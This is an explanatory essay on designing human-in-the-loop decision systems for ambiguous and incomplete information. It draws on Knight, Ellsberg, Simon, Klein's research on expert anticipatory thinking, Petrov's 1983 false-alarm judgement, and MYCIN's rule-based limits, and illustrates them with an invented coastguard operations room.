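# Human-in-the-Loop Design for Decisions Under Ambiguous and Incomplete Information

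## What ambiguity, incomplete information and a human in the loop mean

Human-in-the-loop design divides work between people and a machine so that the machine's output takes effect only after a person acts on it. For example, a hospital program may recommend how urgently a patient needs care and leave the decision to a nurse. This design matters most when someone has to decide before the facts are known, because the machine's output may then be based on very little evidence. People make such decisions by anticipatory inference, which means they reason from partial evidence to what may happen next so that they can prepare for it as well as predict it. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, a founding work in the economics of uncertainty, argued that people always react to what they infer and not to what they perceive. He was surprised that logicians and psychologists had shown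 so little interest in how people make these inferences.

In ordinary speech, "uncertainty" covers at least four conditions. They need different remedies, so a designer needs to know which one is causing the problem.

### Four conditions

Known risk is the mildest form of uncertainty. Nobody knows how a single case will turn out, but people know the odds across many cases. In Knight's example, some champagne bottles burst in every cellar, but the proportion is nearly constant, so the maker counts the loss as a fixed cost alongside labour and materials. Fire insurance makes losses similarly predictable by pooling many building owners. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure in this way and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot.

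The measurement depends on having a group of similar cases. A mathematician can calculate the odds for a perfect die from first principles, but an insurer has to count past fires to estimate the odds that a building will burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because too few other decisions resemble his. He makes an estimate, then estimates how far to trust it. Knight did not think the line between measurable and unmeasurable cases was sharp. Every case resembles others to some degree but never completely, so people can always form a class of "similar" cases by loosening the standard of similarity, and someone has to judge when the class has become too loose to be useful.

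Incomplete information is a different problem, in which relevant facts exist but are not available when somebody has to decide. A doctor faces this problem when she cannot wait for a blood test result before starting treatment, even though the sample already contains the answer.

Ambiguity means that the available evidence fits more than one explanation, or gives no firm basis for probabilities. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the classic illustration. In the version on EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player names a colour, draws one ball and wins $100 if the colour matches. The chance of drawing red is one in three, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two in three.

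Many people prefer to bet on red. Now change the bets so that yellow wins as well, whichever of the two the player picks. The choice is then between "red or yellow", whose chance is unknown, and "black or yellow", which covers exactly 60 balls of the 90. Many of the same people switch to "black or yellow". Write P for the probability that a player attaches to each colour. The first choice implies

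P(red) > P(black),

and the second implies

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

which reduces to P(black) > P(red). No set of probabilities satisfies both. Leonard Savage's theory, then the leading account of rational choice under uncertainty, required that such a set exist. Ellsberg did not put the pattern down to a slip. Reasonable people chose this way deliberately, he argued, and a simple decision rule could describe what they did. A forecast of "one in three" for red and "one in three" for black would be defensible as arithmetic, and it would hide the very thing to which these people were responding.

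The urn example also shows that ambiguity and incomplete information can overlap. The number of black balls is fixed but unknown, and counting them would turn the ambiguity into a known risk. Outside the laboratory, people often have no such way to find the probabilities.

In an ill-defined situation, the goal, the options or the test of success is still open. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists what a well-structured problem would need. Such a problem would have a definite test for any proposed solution. The solver could represent the starting point, the goal, every state in between, the moves between states, and any knowledge gained along the way. If the problem involved acting on the world, the solver's model would reflect the laws of nature with complete accuracy. All this would take only a practicable amount of computation and search.

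Designing a house fails nearly every criterion for a well-structured problem. The client mentions a budget and a number of rooms, but these are far from enough to test whether a design is good. Nobody can list the options in advance, since an architect might consider a geodesic dome, or ice as a building material. Drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly. For example, nobody foresaw that New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building. Architects cope by working on one piece at a time. Thinking about a house leads them to its floor plan and structure, and thinking about the structure leads them to the roof and heating system. Each piece is a fairly well-structured problem while the architect is working on it, but a later piece can undo an earlier one without the architect noticing.

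Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and depends on the solver's abilities. He thought even chess is well structured only within a single move. He saw no reason why artificial intelligence should need a new kind of process for ill-structured problems, but thought it needed a much larger memory and a way of recognizing which part of that memory had become relevant. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2016) reviewed four decades of later research and largely agreed with him, adding that the same principles apply differently as problems lose structure. Simon's claim about machines was a forecast, since he was arguing from worked examples and small early programs. It also does not settle who is entitled to supply a missing goal or test of success, even if a machine is able to do so.

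### A coastguard operations room

In an invented example, a coastguard operations room receives 1,000 distress-beacon alerts a month, of which 50 are real. A program scores how likely each alert is to be real. Before launching a boat, an officer can phone the beacon's owner and check the harbour and the weather.

False alerts are a known risk. One alert in 20 is real, so a station that launched for every alert would make 19 wasted trips for each real emergency, and it could budget for them. If real alerts average 50 a month over the long run and alerts are independent of one another, about 95 months in 100 will bring between 36 and 64 real ones. A storm that puts several boats in trouble at once breaks the assumption of independence. The program's score refines the odds by sorting alerts into smaller groups, much as an insurer separates timber houses from brick ones. The score can be trusted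 as a measured risk only where the program has data on many similar alerts. For a beacon model that came on the market last month, it is closer to an estimate made without comparable cases.

The officer has incomplete information if he or she doesn't know whether the boat is at its mooring, or whether the owner is ashore with the beacon in his garage. Somebody knows these things or could find out by walking along the quay, so more data would solve the problem, but getting it takes some minutes. Those minutes may matter a great deal to a crew in the water, so the officer still has to decide when to stop checking.

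Suppose the owner doesn't answer the phone, the berth is empty and the wind is rising. These facts fit a boat that is sinking, but they also fit a boat sailing safely whose beacon has come loose from its bracket while the owner's phone is below deck. This is ambiguity, and extra data may not remove it. Before any checks, the odds that an alert is real are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by a ratio, which is how often that evidence turns up in real emergencies divided by how often it turns up in false alarms. If owners fail to answer equally often in both, the ratio is 1, and unanswered calls don't change the odds, however many the officer makes. Another kind of evidence, such as a sighting from a passing ship, might help. But the observation that would settle the matter may be available only to a rescue boat that has already launched.

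The room faces ill-defined problems when a second alert comes in from up the coast and the station has only one lifeboat. The sea is rough enough to endanger the crew, and nobody has decided how much danger to them a one-in-five chance of saving a life would justify, or whether launching to a false alarm is a mistake or proper caution. The options are not fixed either, since the officer might ask a fishing vessel to divert or call a neighbouring station. Data from another 10,000 past alerts would make the estimated odds more precise but would not resolve these difficulties.

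Management research draws a similar line. *From ambiguity to action*, a paper on how business schools teach decision-making, compares estimating a project's length with setting a company's strategy. Everyone agrees what the estimate is for, and with good records of past tasks an analyst can simulate the project many times and report, say, a 90% chance of finishing within three weeks. With strategy, the people involved disagree about what the problem is, and the paper recommends that they frame it together before anyone starts calculating. This recommendation is based on a review of earlier work and one course at an Australian business school, not on a trial. The paper also uses "ambiguous" for both of the harder conditions. That is unhelpful in the operations room, because the station's managers could settle what counts as a justified launch by discussing it, but could not find out that way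 whether the boat is sinking.

### In, on and out of the loop

An officer in the same room can have very different amounts of power, depending on how the program is set up. With a human in the loop, no boat leaves until the officer orders it. With a human on the loop, the program launches the boat unless a watching officer stops it. With the human out of the loop, the program launches the boat and nobody can intervene. Researchers also distinguish finer levels of automation.

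The labels apply to particular actions, so more than one can apply to a single system. Suppose the program closes low-scoring alerts by itself and passes only the rest to the officer. She is in the loop for every launch, but saying only that the system has a human in the loop would be misleading, because she never sees the alerts the program closes, and a real emergency among them could go unnoticed.

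The loop in "human in the loop" was once a literal control loop. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms at a time when divers were nearing their limits and engineers could not yet build a robot to work alone. The intermediate solution was supervisory control, in which a device with sensors, motors and a computer runs itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person at a distance watches it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it.

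A laboratory system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a routine for taking a nut off a bolt. A mechanical arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If a sensor measured more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and repeated the turn. Otherwise, the nut was free and the routine ended. The operator could take over with the control stick or press a stop button at any moment. The arm sent back readings and received instructions, and the next reading showed the effect of each instruction. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, found jobs of this kind in nuclear and chemical plants, in aircraft and ships, and in the monitoring of hospital patients.

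In *Humanwashing* (May 2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues accept that a person in such a system is in a loop, and suggest that Sheridan's diagram of it may be one of the earliest. But they argue that most decision systems in use have no such loop. A lender, for example, gathers information about an applicant from many sources and makes a decision, but nobody expects that decision to feed back to each source and change the information it next supplies. Describing these systems as loops gives the reassurance associated with control engineering, although they lack its feedback path. The authors call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, and see a legal motive for it, since some European data-protection rights cover only fully automated decisions.

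Wilson and colleagues allow one exception, interactive machine learning, which is a full loop because people correct a model and the model changes. But its purpose is to improve the model, not to oversee its decisions, and they regard such systems as far from ready for consequential use.

The argument has two parts, one about the missing return path and one about evidence, and the first is weaker. A checkpoint can work without being a loop. An officer who refuses to launch changes the outcome even though no signal goes back to the beacon. On evidence, Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, a researcher on governments' use of algorithms, who found no empirical support for the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively and warned that oversight rules can help justify the use of flawed ones. They also cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than a hundred studies,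 in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses occurring in decision tasks. This is a demanding comparison, because a pair can do worse than the better partner and still do better than the person alone. *Humanwashing* adds no data of its own, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the person makes the system safer.

Some of the confusion comes from everyday speech, where keeping a colleague "in the loop" means telling her the news without expecting her to do anything. Wilson and colleagues separate this information loop from a control loop, in which the person's decision changes what happens next. Human-factors researchers add to the confusion by calling an operator "out of the loop" when she has lost track of events, even if her controls still work.

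In the operations room, being informed and having control do not always go together. A regional manager who gets a copy of every launch order is informed but controls nothing. An officer who must approve each launch but sees only the program's score has the power to refuse but no grounds for using it. The officer with the telephone is better placed than either because she can learn things that are missing from the program's data and act on them. The station can check whether she does so by counting how often her checks changed a decision and how often the change was right.

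## Finding out how experts infer what may happen next

In the invented coastguard room, 19 in 20 alerts are false, so the most likely explanation for almost any alert is that nobody is in danger. An officer who always assumed this would usually be right, but she would never send help to the people who need it. She therefore has to consider what each alert might turn into and how bad the outcome would be if she were unprepared.

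She also has to ask early, since a crew may be in the water while she checks. On partial evidence she can take a cheap step that keeps the expensive one open, such as calling the lifeboat's crew to the station. On average, this pays when

p × L > C,

where p is the probability that the emergency is real, L is the harm that the early start would avert and C is the cost of calling the crew in. With p at one in 20, the harm averted has to be more than 20 times the cost of a spoiled evening. If the evidence gives no firm value for p, the officer can turn the question round and ask how small p would have to be before she could leave the crew at home.

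Gary Klein, a psychologist who has studied experts at work since the 1980s, puts similar weight on preparation. In *Challenges for Engaging in Anticipatory Thinking*, a talk to the US National Academies of Sciences, Klein (2018) distinguished preparing to respond from trying to predict future states of the world. He wanted analysts to flag high-threat events, not just the most predictable ones, and he considered scoring analysts on forecasting accuracy one of the misguided ways to improve their thinking. His slides give no data for this, and accuracy still matters, because a lifeboat crew that responds to every alert will be exhausted when a real emergency comes. But experts prepare for the right things fairly often and can rarely say how, so a designer who wants a machine to help them has to study how they do it.

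### Recognizing a situation

Klein began by studying firefighters with Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco. Their 1988 report for the US Army, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, describes interviews with the commanders who direct crews at a fire. Each interview covered one unusual incident that had demanded expertise, and the interviews yielded 156 decision points in total. At more than 80% of these, the commander recognized the situation as typical of a kind he knew, and that recognition brought a typical action to mind. Klein and colleagues found any sign of side-by-side comparison of options at fewer than 12% of the decision points (at most 18), although textbooks of the time taught that good decision-makers list their options and compare them.

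They built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In the model, a commander recognizes a scene as familiar, and from that he knows which cues to watch, expects certain things to happen next, has a sense of which goals he can reach, and thinks of a usual course of action. If he has time, he imagines carrying out that action. If he expects it to work, he orders it. If he foresees a problem, he adjusts the action, or drops it and tries the next one that comes to mind. He therefore considers options one at a time and stops at the first that will do.

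The expectation matters most for inferring what may happen next, because events can contradict it. Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* retells the case of a lieutenant at a house fire that did not respond to his crew's efforts as similar fires had. This put him on his guard, and when the fire grew quieter, he decided that the situation was not normal and that he should take no chances. In Klein's own telling, the lieutenant pulled his crew out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards because the main fire was in a basement he did not know about. He withdrew only because the fire had not behaved as he expected.

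The percentages in the fireground report describe how commanders remembered deciding. A commander who weighed two options for a couple of seconds may have forgotten doing so by the time of the interview, and the figures don't show that the recognized action was the best one. *Cognitive Elements of Human Decision Making* (Pohl, 2008) also describes, for designers of decision-support software, a weakness inherent in recognition. People compare a new situation with past experience, and the more the situation differs from that experience, the more the comparison misleads them. Pohl cites Klein's own observation that highly experienced fire captains fall back on novices' methods when an incident lies outside what they know. The danger is that a captain may not notice that an incident is unfamiliar.

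### Fitting the facts to a frame

A second model concerns noticing. Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006), in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, proposed that people trying to understand events always start from some viewpoint, even a minimal one, which the paper calls a frame. A frame may be a story about what happened, a mental map, or a script for how such events usually go. Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*, a short summary on his website, describes sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. The facts suggest an explanation, which then guides the search for more facts.

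Suppose the coastguard officer's first frame is that the beacon is in somebody's garage. She elaborates it by phoning the owner. He doesn't answer, which fits the frame because he may be asleep. Then the harbour reports that the berth is empty. She can preserve the frame by explaining this away, for example by assuming the boat is in a yard for repairs. Or she can question the frame and compare it with others, such as a boat sailing home with a loose beacon or a boat that is sinking. If she adopts one of these, she has reframed the situation, and the wind speed and the boat's last radio call now matter. Both were available ten minutes earlier, but she had no reason to check them while she thought the beacon was in a garage.

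A contributor to the discussion of Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an essay on the theory, noted that experts and novices construct, question, elaborate and replace frames in the same ways. If so, teaching a newcomer this cycle will not make her an expert. Experts have more frames, with more detail in each, so they notice when a detail is missing. A designer therefore has to find out what experts' frames contain and which cues go with them.

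*A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* reports that researchers who study decisions in natural settings have adopted the data/frame model more widely than its rivals. This is evidence that the model is useful, but it doesn't show that the model is correct. Klein, Moon and Hoffman presented it as a theory with hypotheses for others to test, but it is hard to test because it is so flexible. Almost any train of thought will look like elaborating or questioning a frame to an observer who already knows how it ended.

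### Thinking ahead

Researchers usually call anticipatory inference "anticipatory thinking". Klein, David Snowden and Chew Lock Pin define it as imagining how unexpected events may affect plans and practices. They treat it as the forward-looking part of sensemaking and think people turn to it when the margin for error seems to have become too small or when a weak point is exposed. In his 2018 talk, Klein called it "gambling with directed attention". The phrase fits because an officer who watches one boat closely is betting that the others need less attention.

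Futures Garden's *Anticipatory Thinking*, an unsigned note, divides anticipatory thinking into three kinds. In pattern matching, an expert compares the present with past situations and notices a mismatch. In trajectory tracking, the expert follows the direction and speed of change, as a sailor does when reading the water and clouds to trim a sail for the next few minutes. In conditional thinking, the expert works through linked consequences several steps ahead without committing to one sequence, as a chess master does. An officer who is good at pattern matching could be poor at conditional thinking, so an assessor should ask about all three.

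Geden, Smith and colleagues (2019) divide the subject another way, into three directions in time, in *Construction and Validation of an Anticipatory Thinking Assessment*.

- **Prospective branching** starts from the present and works forward to several possible futures, with the signs that would point to each. The officer asks what could follow from an empty berth and a rising wind.
- **Backcasting** starts from one particular future and works back to the warnings that would come before it. She supposes that the crew is in a life raft at midnight, and asks what she would have seen or heard at ten o'clock.
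- **Retrospective branching** starts from the present and works back to several possible pasts. The beacon is transmitting now, and she asks what could have set it off.

Backcasting gives the officer a list of things to check, which is useful when prospective branching has produced more possible futures than she can follow. Retrospective branching resembles ordinary diagnosis, but it also helps her decide what to prepare for, because that depends on what has already happened. For example, she doesn't need to send a boat if the beacon went off because a child pressed the button.

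Geden and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of anticipatory thinking. They define it as the deliberate exploration and analysis of relevant alternative states of a system, and they exclude planning. Klein's definition includes preparing to respond. The difference matters a lot for a machine in an operations room, because a program could meet the narrower definition by listing twenty possible futures and still leave the officer with no idea which one warrants a phone call.

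### Petrov's judgement

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had to pass his judgement up the chain of command, where others would decide whether to retaliate. He reported that the alarm was false. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, not the flames of rocket engines.

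Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews years later. His screens suggested one frame, an American attack. But he expected a first strike to involve a mass of missiles, since a small one would do limited damage and invite a devastating reply, and five missiles did not fit that frame. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar operators, a separate source, reported nothing. He questioned the attack frame and replaced it with another, a fault in the system, which explained the five reported launches better.

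An attack would be unlikely to involve only five missiles, but a malfunction could easily show that number, so the small count made an attack much less likely. The absence of missiles on radar was much weaker evidence in the first minutes, because real missiles would still have been below the radar's horizon. It became stronger evidence only as time passed, and Petrov had to report before it had become much stronger. He later said that he had not been certain.

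The case also complicates the advice to prepare for the dangerous possibility. Preparing takes an evening in the coastguard room, but a report of an attack from Petrov's bunker would have led the Soviet leadership to prepare for war at a time of high tension, which could itself have started one. Treating the warning as real was therefore not a safe choice for Petrov, because either kind of error could have been catastrophic.

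People know this story because it ended well. Had the attack been real and small, the same reasoning would have produced a disastrous report, and Petrov probably would not have been interviewed about it. One success cannot show how reliable such reasoning is, but it does show that a person can have relevant information that the alarm lacks. Petrov's knowledge of American strategy and of the satellites' short record was private information that no improvement in the screens would have supplied.

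### Noticing a signal and acting on it

Petrov was free to report his own view, but most experts work in teams, and an experiment by Singapore's Ministry of Defence suggests that a team can overlook what its members have noticed. Snowden, Klein, Chew and Teh describe it in a chapter of *Thinking about the Future* (Tan and Hoo, eds., 2008). The 34 participants came from the armed forces and homeland security agencies and worked in seven teams of four or five. Each team spent about three hours on one of two scenarios. Military teams planned an operation against an enemy whose real mode of attack differed from the conventional one. Homeland security teams had to work out the nature, place and time of a terrorist threat while the organizers kept sending them reports, some of them wrong or irrelevant.

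Both scenarios led people towards a plausible mistake but also contained faint clues, or weak signals, to the truth. The designers adapted the military scenario from a staff-college exercise that many of the officers already knew, expecting the familiarity to encourage wrong assumptions, which is the risk Pohl warns about.

At three breaks, participants individually wrote down any incidents they thought worth noting, producing 77 anecdotes in total. In a typical group, half the members had noticed the weak signals, and one had worked out the enemy's intention by the end of the first run, when few clues had appeared. Yet in the group discussions, observers saw teams either raise the signals and dismiss them or never mention them. Someone who studied only the teams' plans would have concluded that nobody had noticed the signals.

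The organizers then interrupted the work with exercises meant to make people think more flexibly. In Marvin Cohen's "crystal ball" exercise, a facilitator tells the team that its information is right but its assessment is wrong, and the team must find another explanation of the same facts. The exercise resembles the premortem, in which people imagine that their plan has failed and explain why. Before the crystal ball, the teams' assessments followed the misleading path. Afterwards, their assessments came much closer to the truth, and homeland security participants noticed, for example, that the critical day was Singapore's National Day. They also paid more attention to conflicting information when they resumed the work.

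The scenarios were built to make the teams' first assessments wrong, so a facilitator who told them they were wrong was giving them an accurate and valuable hint. In a real operations room, the facilitator would not know whether the first assessment was wrong. A fair test would include cases in which it was right, and would measure how often the exercise led teams to abandon it.

Other exercises had less consistent effects. In "ritualised dissent", a spokesperson presents the team's ideas to another group, then turns away and listens in silence while that group attacks them. Two teams then revised their plans, allowed for surprises and came fairly close to predicting the outcome. Another team heard criticism from a panel of senior experts, incorporated none of it and believed the panel had endorsed its plan. When the organizers questioned that team's members separately, their views differed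 widely, and one had come close to predicting how the scenario would end.

The organizers also asked each person about the team's immediate goal, the threat and what the situation would look like later, which is one way of measuring situation awareness. They called the match between members' answers "calibration". It improved slightly for two of the three homeland security teams and three of the four military teams, and fell for the other two. Among the five that improved, the average gain was 10%. These figures cover all the exercises together, so they don't show whether the crystal ball helped. A higher score isn't always better, because members who all hold the same wrong picture match perfectly. The chapter in Tan and Hoo also notes the challenge of raising the scores without losing useful differences of opinion.

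Seven teams are too few for firm conclusions, and new clues kept arriving during the runs, so the teams would probably have improved somewhat anyway. The chapter mentions a control group but gives no figures for it. Two of its authors came from the companies that supplied the exercises. The finding about individuals and groups is more secure than the findings about remedies, because it rests on notes that people wrote alone and does not depend on the exercises having worked. An assessor can easily apply it by asking each team member for a private judgement before the discussion starts.

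### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

Studying how experts make predictions assumes that their judgment is worth recovering. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave reasons to doubt this in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He gathered the available studies comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas, on questions such as who would recover from a psychosis, succeed in training or reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did as well as the clinician or better. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same file, while a clinician's answer may vary with the time of day and the previous patient.

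Meehl described a now-famous exception. A formula may predict with high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The coastguard officer who learns by telephone that a beacon fell off a shelf has the same kind of reason to overrule a formula. But in 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions, and that the errors they introduce outweigh the ones they correct.

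Klein's research on firefighters and Meehl's on clinicians seem to support opposite conclusions about whether to trust expert intuition. Daniel Kahneman, whose research had documented errors of intuitive judgement, spent several years working through the disagreement with Klein. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues indicate what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting and chess meet both conditions reasonably well, but picking individual shares and forecasting politics many years ahead do not, however senior the forecaster. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, since people can feel just as sure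 when the conditions aren't met.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Robin Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician known for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his record looked superb because he was infecting them with the disease he predicted.

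The coastguard room meets one of the two conditions but only partly meets the other. Wind, tide and drifting hulls behave regularly, so the cues are informative. Feedback, however, depends on what the officer decides. If she launches a boat, she learns within hours whether the emergency was real, but if she closes the alert, she usually learns nothing unless somebody rings the owner the next day. If officers launch for 100 alerts a month and close 900, they can become good at judging the kinds of alert they launch for and stay ignorant about the rest. The station could fix this by following up a random sample of closed alerts.

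Petrov's judgement fails the second condition, since nobody had ever practised on real nuclear attacks. He later spoke of a gut feeling, but the reasons he gave were about strategy and engineering, and they should be judged on their merits. The conditions therefore matter when choosing whom to study. If they hold, an experienced officer's hunch is evidence even if she can't explain it; otherwise, an assessor should ask for her reasons and discount the hunch.

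### Recording what experts know

Klein and his co-workers developed an interview technique for this purpose during the fireground study. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* describes it as a retrospective interview about an actual, non-routine event. It grew out of John Flanagan's critical incident technique, published in 1954. In *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (1989), Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor added probes to bring out the perceptions and judgements behind each decision. They report interviews with tank platoon leaders, paramedics, structural engineers and computer programmers, among others, and they used the results to build and evaluate expert systems.

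The first step is to choose which incidents to study. *Critical Incident Technique*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), recommends choosing rare, challenging or emergency events and interviewing the person who made the main decisions. Hard cases show expertise that routine ones don't require. But a designer who collects only dramatic rescues will learn a lot about decisions to launch and very little about decisions to close an alert. For the coastguard room, a better set would include real emergencies that the officers caught, false alarms they launched for and, above all, real emergencies they nearly missed.

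The interviewer then takes the officer through the same incident several times. A typical interview has four passes.

1. The officer tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer does not interrupt.
2. Together they build a timeline and check it against the log. They mark each point at which the officer made a decision or changed her mind about what was going on.
3. The interviewer returns to each marked point with probes. What did you see or hear? What did you expect to happen next? Was this typical, and of what? What else could you have done?
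4. The interviewer changes the facts. What would you have done if the berth had been occupied? What would a new officer have missed?

The third pass produces most of the information, which can be recorded in a table with a row for each decision point. In this invented row, the officer is dealing with the empty berth and the unanswered phone.

| Cue | Expectation | Surprise | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
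| The berth is empty, the owner doesn't answer and the wind is rising. | If the boat is sailing home safely, each new position from the beacon will be nearer the harbour. | Three positions in a row lie further downwind, about as far apart as a drifting boat would travel. | Call the lifeboat's crew to the station and ask the nearest ship to look. Launch if no ship can get there quickly. |

Interviewers are most likely to leave the expectation column thin, because people rarely mention what they expected unless it failed to happen. In this case, the officer's expectations explain her action. Drifting positions don't fit well with a boat sailing home, but a beacon that had washed overboard would drift in much the same way. She has therefore dropped one harmless explanation and kept another, and she prepares for the worst while a ship investigates.

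Rows from several officers give a designer a list of candidate cues. The designer can check whether the program receives each one. The data probably include the beacon's positions but not the state of the berth. The designer can then use past records to count how often each cue appeared in real emergencies and in false alarms, which no officer can reliably estimate from memory. This division of labour follows Dawes's 1979 argument that people are good at picking out what to look at and much worse at combining the information.

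The interviews have gaps, some of which concern the ability under study. The officer knows how the incident ended, so she will tend to remember the cues that pointed to that outcome and forget those that pointed elsewhere. She may also sincerely report a cue she did not use, since much recognition is too fast for her to observe. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), an early report on the technique, included recall tasks as well as analysis of what people said, which gives a partial check on their accounts.

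According to Geden and colleagues, anticipatory thinking involves recognizing a situation from its cues, extrapolating from one state of affairs to another, and constructing a mental model from the evidence. Interviews about past experience are informative mainly about recognition and construction. They are least informative about extrapolation because the log doesn't record futures that an officer imagined but that never came about, and after a few months she remembers little of them.

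Geden and colleagues built a written test to measure extrapolation directly. The 210 participants, recruited online, had ten minutes for each of two topics, one of which was the effect of smart-home technology on older adults in ten years' time. They wrote down pairs of uncertain events and their impacts, and trained raters scored the answers for originality, detail and the creativity of the link between event and impact. The scores related to other measures of thinking largely as the researchers had predicted. But an original answer may not be worth preparing for, and the researchers deliberately chose topics on which expertise would matter little. The study therefore shows that extrapolation can be scored, but not whether high scorers would make good watch officers.

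The Singapore method of stopping an exercise to ask what will happen next is closer to the real job. A coastguard station could do the same with live alerts. Before the outcome is known, the officer would spend a minute writing down two or three things that might happen, what she would expect to see first in each case, and what she is doing to prepare. Interviewers could then ask her about the possibilities she considered at the time, and the station could count how often her list included what happened.

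## Judging whether rules, neural networks or genetic programming can do the task

A designer can turn what experts report in interviews into a program in several ways. In an expert system, people write the rules. A neural network learns from past cases. Genetic programming breeds many small programs and keeps the ones that score best. Before any of these can run, someone has to specify the relevant facts for the rules, the examples for the network or the score for genetic programming. In an ill-defined situation, nobody has done this yet. Checking whether these exist first takes much less work than building the program and discovering in use that something is missing.

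### Expert systems need a closed list of facts

An expert system has a knowledge base of if–then rules and an inference engine that matches them to the facts of a case. When the facts satisfy a rule's conditions, the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, which may satisfy another rule's conditions. The engine can also work backwards from a possible conclusion and ask the user for the facts that would establish it.

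MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. It asked about symptoms and laboratory results, then recommended antibiotics. When used as intended, it scored better than medical students and practising physicians and about as well as specialists, according to *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984).

Whoever writes a rule-based program must first list every kind of thing it can have information about. MYCIN's list covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. If a user named a bacterium that scientists had identified only after MYCIN was complete, it returned "unrecognized response". That failure is fairly safe because the user can see it, but McCarthy described a worse one. When a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended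 only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually unable to detect their own limits. He expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too, so MYCIN worked only if its user supplied the common sense.

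The same thing can happen with three invented rules for the coastguard room.

1. If the beacon's position is inside the harbour, the boat is at its mooring.
2. If the boat is at its mooring, nobody aboard is in danger.
3. If nobody aboard is in danger, close the alert.

One night, a faulty heater fills the cabin of a moored boat with carbon monoxide, and someone aboard sets off the beacon. The program closes the alert. It has applied the rules correctly, and each rule holds in nearly every past case, but whoever wrote the second rule was thinking about the sea. The list of facts has no entry for heaters or gas, so the officer can't record what is different about this alert. The rule writer can add an exception for gas, but the first rule will still fail when a boat sinks in the harbour entrance. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, none of which covers the heater.

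Definite rules also suit partial evidence badly, so MYCIN's authors attached a number between −1 and 1, a certainty factor, to each rule. A positive number raises belief in the conclusion and a negative one lowers it. The number describes a change in belief, not how likely the conclusion is overall. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a paper that dates from the 1980s, sets out the arithmetic. If two rules with factors x and y bear on the same conclusion, their combined factor is

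x + y − xy, if both are positive,

x + y + xy, if both are negative,

(x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|), if one is positive and the other negative.

In Heckerman's example, liking parties counts 0.8 towards a person being an extrovert, and liking solo backpacking counts −0.5. Together they give 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. If being an extrovert counts 0.4 towards doing social work, the program multiplies 0.6 by 0.4 and gets 0.24.

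The arithmetic is simple because it treats each piece of evidence as independent. Heckerman showed that it agrees with probability theory only if the pieces are independent of one another both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Suppose an unanswered call to a boat's owner counts 0.5 towards an emergency. Two unanswered calls then count 0.75, and three count 0.875. But if the owner's phone has a flat battery, all three calls went unanswered for the same reason, and the program has counted one clue three times. Pieces of ambiguous evidence often share a cause in this way.

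It was also unclear what number an expert should give. MYCIN's factors were defined in terms of probabilities, but Heckerman found that under this definition the order of the evidence mattered. Starting from a probability of 0.4, a factor of 0.7 followed by one of −0.5 gives 0.41, while reversing them gives 0.76. MYCIN's combination formulas avoid this by departing from the definition.

Even with a clear definition, experts find such numbers hard to supply. In 1987, Hink and Woods, in *How Humans Process Uncertain Knowledge*, warned the engineers who interview experts that people can reliably use only about seven levels when they judge confidence. An expert who answers "0.62" probably means something like "fairly likely". Experts also neglect base rates. In a well-known problem by Kahneman and Tversky, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies colours correctly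 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was green. Most people put the chance that it was green near 80%, but the right answer is

0.15 × 0.80 / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.41.

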